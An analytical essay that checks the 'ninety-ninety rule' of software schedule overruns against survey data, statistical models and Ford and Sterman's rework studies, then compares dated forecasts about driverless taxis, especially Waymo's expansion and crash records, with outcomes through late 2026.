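Jacob Kaplan-Moss, who writes about managing software teams, quotes figures from McKinsey and *Harvard Business Review* that show the same pattern.

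| Projects | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues' 72 projects | 34% | 22% |
| IT projects on average (McKinsey) | 45% | 7% |
| Software projects with budgets above $15 million (McKinsey) | 66% | 33% |
| The worst sixth of IT projects (*Harvard Business Review*) | Over 200% | Almost 70% |

Companies can meet a delivery date by cutting features as well as by adding staff. Even the worst sixth of projects in the last row ran late by less than the 80 percent in Cargill's joke. Adding the familiar 30 percent to a schedule is therefore a poor way to predict a delivery date, and on these figures 30 percent is more likely too high than too low.

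Some estimates are higher. In the chapter *Estimation* of his book on software schedules, Steve McConnell cites a 1994 work by Jones for the claim that most projects overshoot their schedules by 25 to 100 percent. The rule's 80 percent overrun falls toward the top of that range. McConnell adds that a few organizations predict their schedules to within 10 percent.

All of these figures predate AI coding tools. If those tools speed up coding more than testing, they may not shorten projects much. Fred Brooks's rule of thumb gives coding a sixth of the schedule, so by that rule a tool that wrote all the code instantly would save only a sixth of the time.

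### The 189 percent figure

The best-known statistic on late software projects seems to confirm the rule. The *Chaos Report*, first published by the consultancy Standish Group in 1994, said that 31.1 percent of software projects would be cancelled and that 52.7 percent would cost 189 percent of their estimates. That is close to the 180 percent in Cargill's rule, though his figure is for time rather than money.

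In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found three incompatible descriptions of the 189 percent figure in Standish's own publications. In one, projects cost 189 percent of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89 percent. In another, they overran by 189 percent, so they cost nearly three times the estimate. In the third, the average included cancelled projects, but Standish didn't explain how. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's table of overruns by size, they got about 89 percent.

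Even that figure covers only projects that missed some target. About 16 percent of projects met all their targets. If those projects had no overrun, the average overrun for completed projects falls to about 68 percent.

The sample may explain why this is still twice what the academic surveys found. According to a later Standish publication, the researchers contacted IT executives in 1994, "asking them to share failure stories." Standish's questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that finished under budget, so these may have been counted as small overruns or as none. Standish refused to explain its methods to Jørgensen and Moløkken, saying this would be like giving its business away. Jørgensen and Moløkken conclude that nobody has good reason to rely on the figure, though they don't claim to have proved it wrong.

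Standish's figure then fell to 142 percent in 1996, 69 in 1998, 45 in 2000 and 43 in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that companies improved so fast, and think the later samples may have contained fewer failure stories. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was also worried. According to the software news site InfoQ, Standish held back the 1996 survey while it investigated why overruns had dropped while the share of projects that failed rose from 31 to 40 percent.

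The figure did some harm in the meantime. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a report on a project that had cost about two and a half times its estimate. The report's writers concluded that this wasn't so bad, because the industry average was worse.

### Why the average project is later than the typical one

A project can't take less than zero time, but it can take ten times as long as planned, so a few very late projects can pull the average far above the median. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the software engineer Bernhardsson (2019) gives the example of a task planned for one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, as planned, but the average is 1.17 weeks.

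Bernhardsson's fuller model assumes that the ratio of actual to estimated time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the median ratio is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the mean is

*m* × e^(σ²/2).

With *m* = 1 and σ = 1, half of all tasks finish within their estimates, but tasks take 1.65 times their estimates on average. One task in 20 takes more than 5.2 times its estimate, and one in 100 takes more than ten times.

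This can make a project late even when every estimate in its plan has an even chance of being met. For three such tasks done one after another, each estimated at a week, Bernhardsson calculates a median total of 3.98 weeks, an overrun of 33 percent. Quick tasks don't save enough time to make up for slow ones. With many tasks, the overrun approaches 65 percent if the tasks are independent.

He then tested the model on a set of estimates and actual times that he found online. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1 and the mean was 1.81, so the average can match the ninety-ninety rule almost exactly even when the typical task is on time. Bernhardsson warns that other datasets may give different results. His best-fitting curve had an even heavier tail than the lognormal, with one task in 100 taking 32 times its estimate and an infinite mean, so a sample can establish little about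 the most extreme overruns.

A second set of records supports the model, although nobody outside the company can check them. *Task estimation*, an essay on the Substack These Are Systems, describes a team that shipped a rewrite after two years instead of six months and then began to time its tasks, mostly to within five minutes. Tasks estimated at two, five and 13 hours had the same distribution of ratios of actual to estimated time, a lognormal with a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.6. Much as Hofstadter's law predicts, the mean stayed there even when the developers tried to allow for the law.

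Both datasets cover tasks, and whole projects may look different. A reader of *Task estimation* reported that in his project records, one in ten finished within the estimate, half took up to twice as long and one in ten took more than four times as long. He published no data either, but if he is right, the typical project overruns its estimate by more than Cargill's.

### A few very expensive failures

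Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, which they said concealed a "fat tail" of much worse outcomes. Their article appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, and it seems to be the source of the statistic Kaplan-Moss quotes from that magazine, that one project in six overran its budget by more than 200 percent.

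If a sixth of the projects overran by 200 percent, they add 33 points to the average overrun. For the average to be 27 percent, the other five sixths must have averaged about 8 percent under budget. Hardly any of these projects would have had an overrun close to 27 percent, since most did better and a minority did far worse.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that cost overruns follow a power law. In a power law with index *a*, the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). If *a* = 1.5, each doubling of *x* makes the chance 2.8 times smaller, however large *x* already is. In Bernhardsson's lognormal model, the chance of exceeding a given multiple of the estimate becomes 2.9 times smaller when the multiple goes from two to four, 4.4 times smaller from four to eight, and shrinks by a larger factor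 with each further doubling. The two models can therefore give similar probabilities for ordinary projects but very different ones for the worst overruns.

The power law applies to cost. Schedules may have a lighter tail, if the worst sixth in Kaplan-Moss's figures is any guide.

### Whether forecasts improve near the end

Managers might reasonably expect their forecasts to improve as they learn more during a project. Textbooks illustrate this with the "cone of uncertainty", a graph in which the range of possible outcomes narrows as a project advances. Barry Boehm published it in 1981, with a footnote saying that he had determined the ranges "subjectively." Laurent Bossavit writes in *The Cone of Uncertainty* that he taught from the graph for years before he looked up the original and found the footnote. At least two other writers had mistaken the graph for data.

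*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) uses data from Landmark Graphics, the Houston software company where Little worked. The company collected new estimates throughout its projects. The accuracy of the estimates followed a lognormal distribution, and the range of uncertainty was nearly the same at every stage.

Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) replots the Landmark records, which cover 121 projects and 882 estimates. The largest underestimates shrink as projects advance, but only because nobody forecasts a total shorter than the time already spent. When a share *p* of a project's actual duration has passed, the ratio of actual to forecast duration can't exceed 1/*p*. Even if managers learn nothing, this limit falls from 2 at the halfway point to 1.11 at 90 percent.

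Suppose a project will take 100 days, and on day 90 its manager predicts that it will finish on day 95. His forecast of the total time is off by only 5 percent, but his forecast of the remaining time is off by half, because he expects five more days and the project needs ten. Forecasts of the total can therefore become more accurate while forecasts of the remaining time stay just as inaccurate. The manager in Cargill's joke underestimates the total by almost as much as possible. On day 90 of a 180-day project, he expects it to take 100 days, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. The largest possible factor is 2, because 90 days have already passed.

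The Landmark data leave out cancelled projects, so they probably understate how badly forecasts can go wrong. McConnell, who popularized the cone of uncertainty, replied to its critics that it shows the best case, and his company, Construx, still describes it that way in its poster *Cone of Uncertainty*. Bossavit objects that a cone that describes only the best case has no predictive power.

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks cited similar findings from studies of government contractors. Estimates that were too long came down steadily as the work went on, while estimates that were too short barely changed until about three weeks before the scheduled finish. A manager who is behind finds out, or admits it, when the deadline is close. Shape of Code suggests that managers hold back news of a delay because it makes them look bad.

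### The 90 percent syndrome

This evidence shows only that people are slow to notice a delay, not that work slows down. Ford and Sterman (2003) studied the slowdown itself in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*. In this syndrome, which is close to Cargill's joke, a project reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time.

They give two examples from semiconductor companies, under code names. These are chip projects, although much of the design work consists of writing code.

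| | Python | Rattlesnake |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 39 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Actual duration | 69 weeks | 81 weeks |
| Overrun | 77% | 138% |
| Share complete at the original deadline | 73% | 79% |
| How many times slower the work went after the deadline | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Share of total time spent on the last tenth | About 16% | About 28% |

The last two rows follow from the others if each project moved at a steady pace after its deadline. Both projects slowed down, as the rule predicts, but in neither did the last tenth take close to half the time. Python's overrun almost matches Cargill's 80 percent, but most of its delay came from the last quarter of the work going at half speed, whereas in Cargill's rule the last tenth goes at a ninth of the speed.

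Ford and Sterman blame work that looks finished but isn't. When engineers complete a task, it counts as progress. If their own checks miss a mistake in it, the next group builds on that mistake. Rattlesnake's plan left no time to redo work, and engineers found its problems only when they tested the first prototype. They revised the design, built a second prototype, and found more problems.

A simple version of this can reproduce Cargill's numbers exactly. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, does one a day, and gets a share *q* of them right. After 100 days it has to redo 100(1 − *q*) tasks. It gets the same share of those right, which leaves 100(1 − *q*)² to do a third time, and so on. The total is

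100 + 100(1 − *q*) + 100(1 − *q*)² + … = 100/*q* days.

| Share right each time (*q*) | Total days | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 111 | 11% |
| 0.77 | 130 | 30% |
| 0.65 | 155 | 55% |
| 0.56 | 180 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100% |

If *q* = 0.56 and the team tests nothing until it has attempted every task once, it reports 90 finished tasks on day 90, but only 50 of them are right and 90 days of work remain. A team that tests each task the day it does it also needs 180 days, but it knows on day 90 that it has finished only 50 tasks, and the last tenth of the tasks takes a tenth of the time. In this model, how late the project is depends on the number of mistakes, but the end looks slow only if the team discovers them late.

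In real projects, engineers also have to wait for other groups, and a mistake can spoil the work that depends on it. Ford and Sterman built a computer simulation that included both problems. When they set it to imitate the Python project, total work came to 1.55 times the project's scope, which corresponds to *q* = 0.65. The model assumed that the project never lacked staff or equipment, yet it still ran far behind schedule, so adding people would not have helped much.

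Managers can shorten such a project by overlapping its phases more. In the simulation, 50 percent more overlap cut the duration by 22 percent but raised the mistakes that reached customers from 5 to 6.7 percent of the project's scope, an increase that a company would miss if it tracked only the delivery date.

In a companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), Ford and Sterman argue that engineers can also make the syndrome worse by deliberately hiding known mistakes from managers and colleagues, which causes further delay and lowers the quality of the product.

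The simulation shows that undiscovered mistakes are enough to cause a slowdown like Python's, but not how often they do. Ford and Sterman say that the syndrome is common in software, construction and consumer electronics, but they chose their two examples to illustrate it.

### Projects that never seem to get closer to the end

*Ninety-Ninety Rule* cites Hartree's maxim that the time left on a project tends to become constant. Bossavit's example is the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*, which was due the following year for 15 years in a row.

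Hartree's maxim is exactly true of a project that has the same chance of finishing each day until it finishes. If that chance is one in 90, the expected time remaining is 90 days, no matter how long people have already worked on it. A search for a bug might be like this if each failed attempt reveals nothing about where to look next.

With a heavy tail, the outlook gets worse as time passes. Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, considers a project whose duration follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. The chance that it lasts longer than *t* is *t*^(−*a*), where *t* starts at 1. Among projects that have already lasted until *t*, the ratio of final duration to *t* has the same distribution for every *t*, with a mean of *a*/(*a* − 1). The expected time remaining is therefore

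*t*/(*a* − 1).

At *a* = 2, the average time remaining equals the time already spent, so a project that has run for a year will take another year on average, and one still running after two years will take two more. At *a* = 3 the average remainder is half the time already spent, and at *a* = 1 or below it is infinite. A few very long projects pull these averages well above the median. At *a* = 2, an unfinished project has an even chance of ending within another 41 percent of the time already spent.

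On day 90, all three patterns can give the same answer for Cargill's project. They part ways afterward.

| Days so far | Days left, ninety-ninety rule | Expected days left, Hartree | Expected days left, Pareto with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 150 | 30 | 90 | 150 |

The rule is the most optimistic of the three, because it implies that the project will end. Bernhardsson's lognormal model is more pessimistic. For a project estimated at 100 days, the expected duration at the start is 165 days. If the project is still unfinished on day 100, the expected time remaining is 177 days, and if it is unfinished on day 200, it is 219 days.

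These calculations use only the time that has passed. Cook advises anyone who knows more, such as which parts are complete, to use that information too. Managers can also limit long delays, for example by dropping a feature that takes too long to build, as one of Cook's readers notes. There is also little evidence that durations follow a Pareto distribution. The power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues report is for cost, and Little's data on durations fit a lognormal distribution.

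### Overruns without a slow finish

Several causes of overruns have nothing to do with how the work goes near the end.

One is selection, which affects bids as well as published dates. If a job will cost $100,000 and five companies honestly estimate it at $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000, a customer who accepts the lowest bid gets an overrun of 25 percent. Bergeron and St-Arnaud found that estimates were less accurate when companies set their prices to win the contract, but so few companies did this, or admitted to it, that the difference may be due to chance.

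Another is growing scope. The team in *Task estimation* learned during its rewrite what the new software would need to do, and so built more than it had estimated. The completion criterion determines whether that counts as an overrun or a larger project. Scope can also shrink, which hides delays. Standish claimed that only 7.3 percent of projects delivered all the functions in their original specification, though this figure is as doubtful as the 189 percent.

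Some underestimates are deliberate. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg and Bruzelius draw on several hundred projects in 20 countries, mostly infrastructure such as bridges and railways, to argue that promoters of multibillion-dollar projects mislead parliaments and the public to get approval. But Ford and Sterman report that even experienced managers who expect some work to need repeating often have to plan with "stretch objectives", because management believes these targets keep people motivated. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that software projects for public clients tend to have larger effort overruns than similar projects for private clients, which is consistent with political influence but could have other explanations.

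Projects may also finish early less often than they could. In the survey by Jenkins and colleagues, only 4 percent of projects finished ahead of schedule. Shape of Code points out that managers who find they have spare time have a reason to keep it, since something may still go wrong. Even if estimates were too high as often as too low, keeping the spare time would make the average project late.

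The word "estimate" can mean a best guess, a budget or a bid. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, think this imprecision contributes to overruns and makes accuracy figures hard to interpret.

### How much of the rule the records support

Most software projects in every survey were late or over budget, which supports the rule's claim that projects overrun their forecasts. But the rule's factor of 1.8 is too large for a typical project. If the median delay is 22 percent, as Jenkins and colleagues' figure suggests, and ratios of actual to planned time are lognormal with σ between 0.5 and 1, then between a fifth and a third of projects take more than 1.8 times as long as planned. In that case, the factor would be a sensible allowance for a planner who wants to be fairly safe, but it would be pessimistic as a best guess.

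The claim that the last tenth of the work takes half the time has much weaker support. Ford and Sterman documented a slowdown and a plausible cause, but only in two chip projects, where the last tenth took 16 and 28 percent of the time. The large surveys recorded only totals, so they can't show whether projects slowed down near the end. Selection, growing scope and deliberate understatement could produce the same totals in projects that never slowed down.

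The overrun records are almost no evidence for the reliability claim. In those records, a project is finished when its owners say it is. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, the changes that made delivery earlier also increased the number of mistakes that reached the customer.

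## Driverless cars: dated forecasts against what happened

Driverless cars are a clearer test than software projects because anyone can check whether they are carrying passengers without a driver, and because forecasters tended to name a year.

### What the companies promised

Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reported that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true, even late. Ford, for example, thought it could bring driverless technology to market in 2021. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion.

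Extending these forecasts by a fixed multiplier would not have made them accurate. If an executive promised in 2017 that a driverless car would arrive by 2020, the ninety-ninety rule's factor of 1.8 moves the date to mid-2022, which was still too early by Brooks's scoring. Argo shut down, so no later date would have made its forecast correct.

In early 2019, Elon Musk said that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by 2020. According to Brooks, there were none at the start of 2023. In October 2025, Musk said that Tesla's service in Austin, which began with 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. A month later, he promised only to double the fleet.

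Waymo's recent promises have been much more accurate. Brooks notes that it promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more cities for 2026, and had opened in all five by February 24. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* announced the last four, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, on the same day. A forecaster who had added 80 percent to that schedule would have been badly wrong. Unlike the executives of 2017, who were promising something nobody had done, Waymo was by then repeating something it had already done in five other places.

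### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions, partly to temper the industry's promises, and committed to scoring them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct, since Brooks doesn't count Waymo's small early service in Chandler, Arizona |
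| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Correct, but there is still no such lane |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major city | 2023 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct; Waymo reached 10 metropolitan areas in 2026 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No sign of it |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks declared it correct in mid-2026 |
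| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo seemed to offer this by the end of 2024 |

In 2026, Brooks concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" in his predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight. Many people in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks's record is less impressive than his correct predictions suggest. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2021 is correct if it happens in 2021, in 2050 or never. The table shows that he was right to distrust the companies, but it hardly tests whether he could predict the year anything would happen. He is open about this weakness, and re-marked his freeway lane prediction as too optimistic even though it had counted as correct. His prediction about a ban on human drivers also has a deadline, 2031, and he now thinks that part is in grave danger of being wrong.

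The last row is hard to score. At the start of 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He used to color his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, but he added a fourth color, "hemming and hawing," for outcomes that look like the predicted event but that he thinks fall short of what companies had promised. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups of people Waymo needs to keep its cars going: customer agents who take calls from passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open.

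He has a point, because companies had promised cars that drive themselves, and remote helpers cost money. But in the same post he relaxes his definition for the 50-city prediction, so that services with remote helpers count. This makes that prediction harder to get right, so he isn't doing it to make his record look better. But if he applied the relaxed definition to the 2032 prediction too, that prediction would be about eight years too pessimistic.

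His reason for declaring the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early has also weakened. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had 15 by late September 2026, so it would need to grow by a factor of 3.3 to reach 50. He will probably still be right, since Waymo said in February that it was laying the groundwork for 20 or more cities, far short of 50.

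### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. He wanted to test the general principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent, but by 2018 he had lowered it to below 50 percent.

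He lost the bet. The first service that might have qualified opened in Phoenix in 2022, and in July 2023 he thought service in ten cities was still at least a couple of years away. In hindsight, he would have started with a probability of 30 to 40 percent, but he thinks 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

Christiano disputes that people were wildly optimistic about driverless cars in the 2010s. He consulted three people who worked on them, and they told him that even odds seemed crazy. In his experience, the optimism appeared in company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements. If his acquaintances were typical, Brooks's chart of executives' promises is a poor guide to what engineers believed, and a forecaster could have done better by asking the engineers than by correcting the promises.

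Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on February 24, 2026. Counting from April 2016, that took about 118 months instead of the forecast 87, an overrun of 36 percent. This is larger than the 22 percent delay in the one software survey that measured delays, but much smaller than the 80 percent overrun in the ninety-ninety rule.

When the bets came due, a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast. His median was 2.5 years until members of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities, which gives January 2026. The table compares his two forecasts with the same forecasts corrected for delay.

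| Forecast | Predicted date | Error against February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano in 2016 | July 2023 | 31 months too early |
| The same, with a 30 percent overrun | September 2025 | 5 months too early |
| The same, with the rule's 80 percent overrun | April 2029 | 38 months too late |
| Christiano in 2023 | January 2026 | 1 month too early |
| The same, with the rule's 80 percent overrun | January 2028 | 23 months too late |

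A modest correction would have greatly improved the first forecast, but the correction implied by the ninety-ninety rule would have made both forecasts worse. These are only one person's forecasts about one technology, and the second was accurate partly by luck. Christiano said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and within a minute of posting a median of 2 years he changed it to 2.5. The original median would have been seven months too early.

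The date of the tenth city is also open to argument. In February, Waymo invited only selected riders in its four new cities and promised to open the service to everyone later in the year. If a city counts only when anyone can hail a car there, the tenth came months later. Orlando also isn't one of the 50 largest US cities, and without it Waymo had nine qualifying areas. The tenth was then probably Nashville, where Waymo was operating by the start of September. But San Jose, which Waymo treats as part of the San Francisco Bay Area, is one of the 50, and counting it separately moves the date back to February.

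Readers had a similar argument in July 2023 about Waymo's rival Cruise, which General Motors owned. One listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or seemed to have plans to. Others replied that many riders were still on waiting lists, and that many of Cruise's San Francisco customers could ride only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., in half the city. Anyone who counts Waymo's invited riders in 2026 should also count Cruise's limited service in 2023, but the total would still have been below ten cities.

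A count of cities also doesn't show how large each service is. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco but only dozens in Denver. Some of Christiano's bets avoided this problem by requiring a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. His median forecast for that version was 3.5 years, or January 2027.

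### Two times when delay looked like failure

In 2004, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and nobody won. Five teams finished the next race, in 2005. Anyone who had concluded from the first race that the problem would take many years was wrong within two. But a desert course has no pedestrians or city traffic, so the second race was little more than a convincing demonstration. It is evidence that early progress can be quick, which believers in the ninety-ninety rule don't deny.

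The second case is a better test of pessimism about the late stages. Brooks wrote at the start of 2023 that people were beginning to lose faith that self-driving cars were imminent. He cited a Bloomberg article's complaint that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere, the end of Argo, and Amazon's decision to drop a driverless delivery project. He had taken three rides with Cruise in San Francisco. The cars worked, but they avoided traffic so carefully that the trips took about twice as long as with a human driver. Cruise had about 32 cars and was losing $5 million a day, and Brooks called it "decades away from profitability."

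He was right to doubt Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed the company in December 2024. But anyone who gave up on driverless taxis in general was wrong. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reported 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026.

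People who extrapolated that growth then made the opposite mistake. Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months from May 2023 to April 2025, and eWeek suggested that at that rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. They reached half that. The error came from extrapolating a measured trend that later slowed, not from optimistic planning.

### The record in late 2026

By late September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, most recently Las Vegas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) still reported just over 500,000 paid rides a week, so weekly rides may have grown little since March. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported that Waymo added that coverage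 within a week in October.

Waymo said in February that it was on track for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. At September's rate of about 125 rides per car per week, that would take 8,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To reach a million rides a week on time, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about three months and find passengers for the new cars just as quickly.

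Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless miles, which reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It compares those rates with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
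| With a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human crash rates are partly estimated. For injuries, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of crashes are not reported to the police, a national estimate that may not hold in these cities. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Critics told reporters that it sets new cars with expensive sensors against a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking.

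An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, points the same way. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. There were 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The institute's president warned that the federal system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

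### Whether each nine took equally long

California's disengagement reports are the obvious data for testing Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine takes 20 to 30 months. Companies there have to report disengagements, which happen when a human driver takes over during testing or the software gives up control. The reports go back to 2015, so a forecaster could check whether each tenfold rise in Waymo's miles per disengagement took as long as the last.

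The result would be hard to interpret. The count covers only testing with a person at the wheel, so it leaves out the driverless miles, which matter most. A takeover made out of caution counts the same as one that prevents a crash. The companies also choose where to test. If Waymo moved its test cars from quiet suburbs to central San Francisco, its miles per disengagement could fall even as its software improved.

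California's figures for the driverless service itself avoid some of these problems. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports two kinds of failure for the second and third quarters of 2026.

| Failure | Second quarter | Third quarter | Implied time per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision, however minor | 10.3 per million miles | 6.0 per million miles | About 13 months |
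| A stop for remote help | 4.9 per 1,000 miles | 4.9 per 1,000 miles | No progress |

The cars were improving faster than Karpathy's pace by one measure and not at all by the other. But two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the mix of driving changed between them.

Serious injuries provide a longer record. Waymo had 85 percent fewer than human drivers after 56 million driverless miles, about 90 percent fewer after 127 million and 95 percent fewer after 271 million. Its rate relative to human drivers therefore fell about threefold while its total mileage grew 4.8-fold. If faults were spread evenly across orders of magnitude, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's example, the rate should have fallen 4.8-fold. Under the Duane pattern with an exponent of 0.5, it should have fallen 2.2-fold. The actual fall is between the two, but the latest rate comes from only about three crashes, too few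 to show which pattern fits better.

Crash rates are also a flawed measure of nines because Waymo's figures include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes, and presumably many of them involve somebody hitting a Waymo from behind. Better software can prevent few of those. As Waymo removes its own mistakes, other people's mistakes will cause a larger share of the remaining crashes, and each further nine will seem to take longer even if the engineers work as fast as ever.

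### How much of the delay was about reliability

The tenth city came 31 months after Christiano's date, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay was due to unreliable cars. He thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride-hailing. In July 2023 he also wrote that the technology and regulations were already mature enough for deployment, and that the date of the tenth city therefore depended on many things that could have gone either way.

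The IIHS study supports him on the technology, at least on crashes. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo was running in only a handful of cities. If its cars were already crashing less than human drivers, a high crash rate wasn't what kept them out of other cities. But nobody could have known this in 2021, because showing it took tens of millions of miles of driving. Some of the delay was therefore the time needed to prove that the cars were reliable.

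Regulation set some of the dates. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and by early September Waymo was opening there to the public, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The short gap suggests that Waymo had been waiting for permission. Officials in some of the largest US cities are still reluctant to let it in because of disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs, and greater reliability would not prevent the job losses.

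Money was also a factor. Ford and Volkswagen gave up on Argo, and GM gave up on Cruise, after losing billions. Brooks points out that large corporations have owned all or part of every company that has run a truly driverless taxi service in the US. He doubts that a newcomer could raise enough capital to catch up.

Unreliability still causes delays, though mostly in unfamiliar conditions. During a power cut across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals. Waymo had designed them to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Each car might have coped on an ordinary day. An average failure rate per mile doesn't reveal this kind of risk, because the failures aren't independent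 and a single event can cause hundreds of them.

Freeways were another new condition for Waymo, which stopped using them in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. The episode fits well with Bishop and Bloomfield's saw-tooth pattern, in which reliability drops whenever people use a system in a new way. The pause lasted about ten weeks, which is short compared with the 31 months.

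The need for remote help is harder to classify, because it is a reliability problem that appears as a cost. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Brooks had written that people believed this happened every few miles, though he may have meant any contact with the remote staff rather than a stop. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so if stops were evenly spread, about one trip in 48 included one. About 98% of trips would then have had no stop, which is below two nines (99%), even though the cars seriously injure people about a twentieth as often as human drivers do.

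Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. Nearly 48 percent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no passenger, so it also pays for help on trips that earn nothing. If the rate of stops stays the same, a fleet that drives five times as far will need five times as much help.

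## Forecasts about AI software: where expecting delay misled and where it held

Predictions of the year driverless cars would arrive have usually been too early. Forecasts about AI that runs only on computers have been both too early and too late, and chess has examples of both.

### Hofstadter's law and computer chess

Douglas Hofstadter stated his law in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) while discussing chess programs. People used to estimate that a computer would be world champion in ten years, he wrote, but after ten years the day still seemed more than ten years away. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University predicted in 1957 that it would happen within ten years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, 40 years later instead of ten. The ninety-ninety rule's factor of 1.8 would have moved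 Simon's date only from 1967 to 1975.

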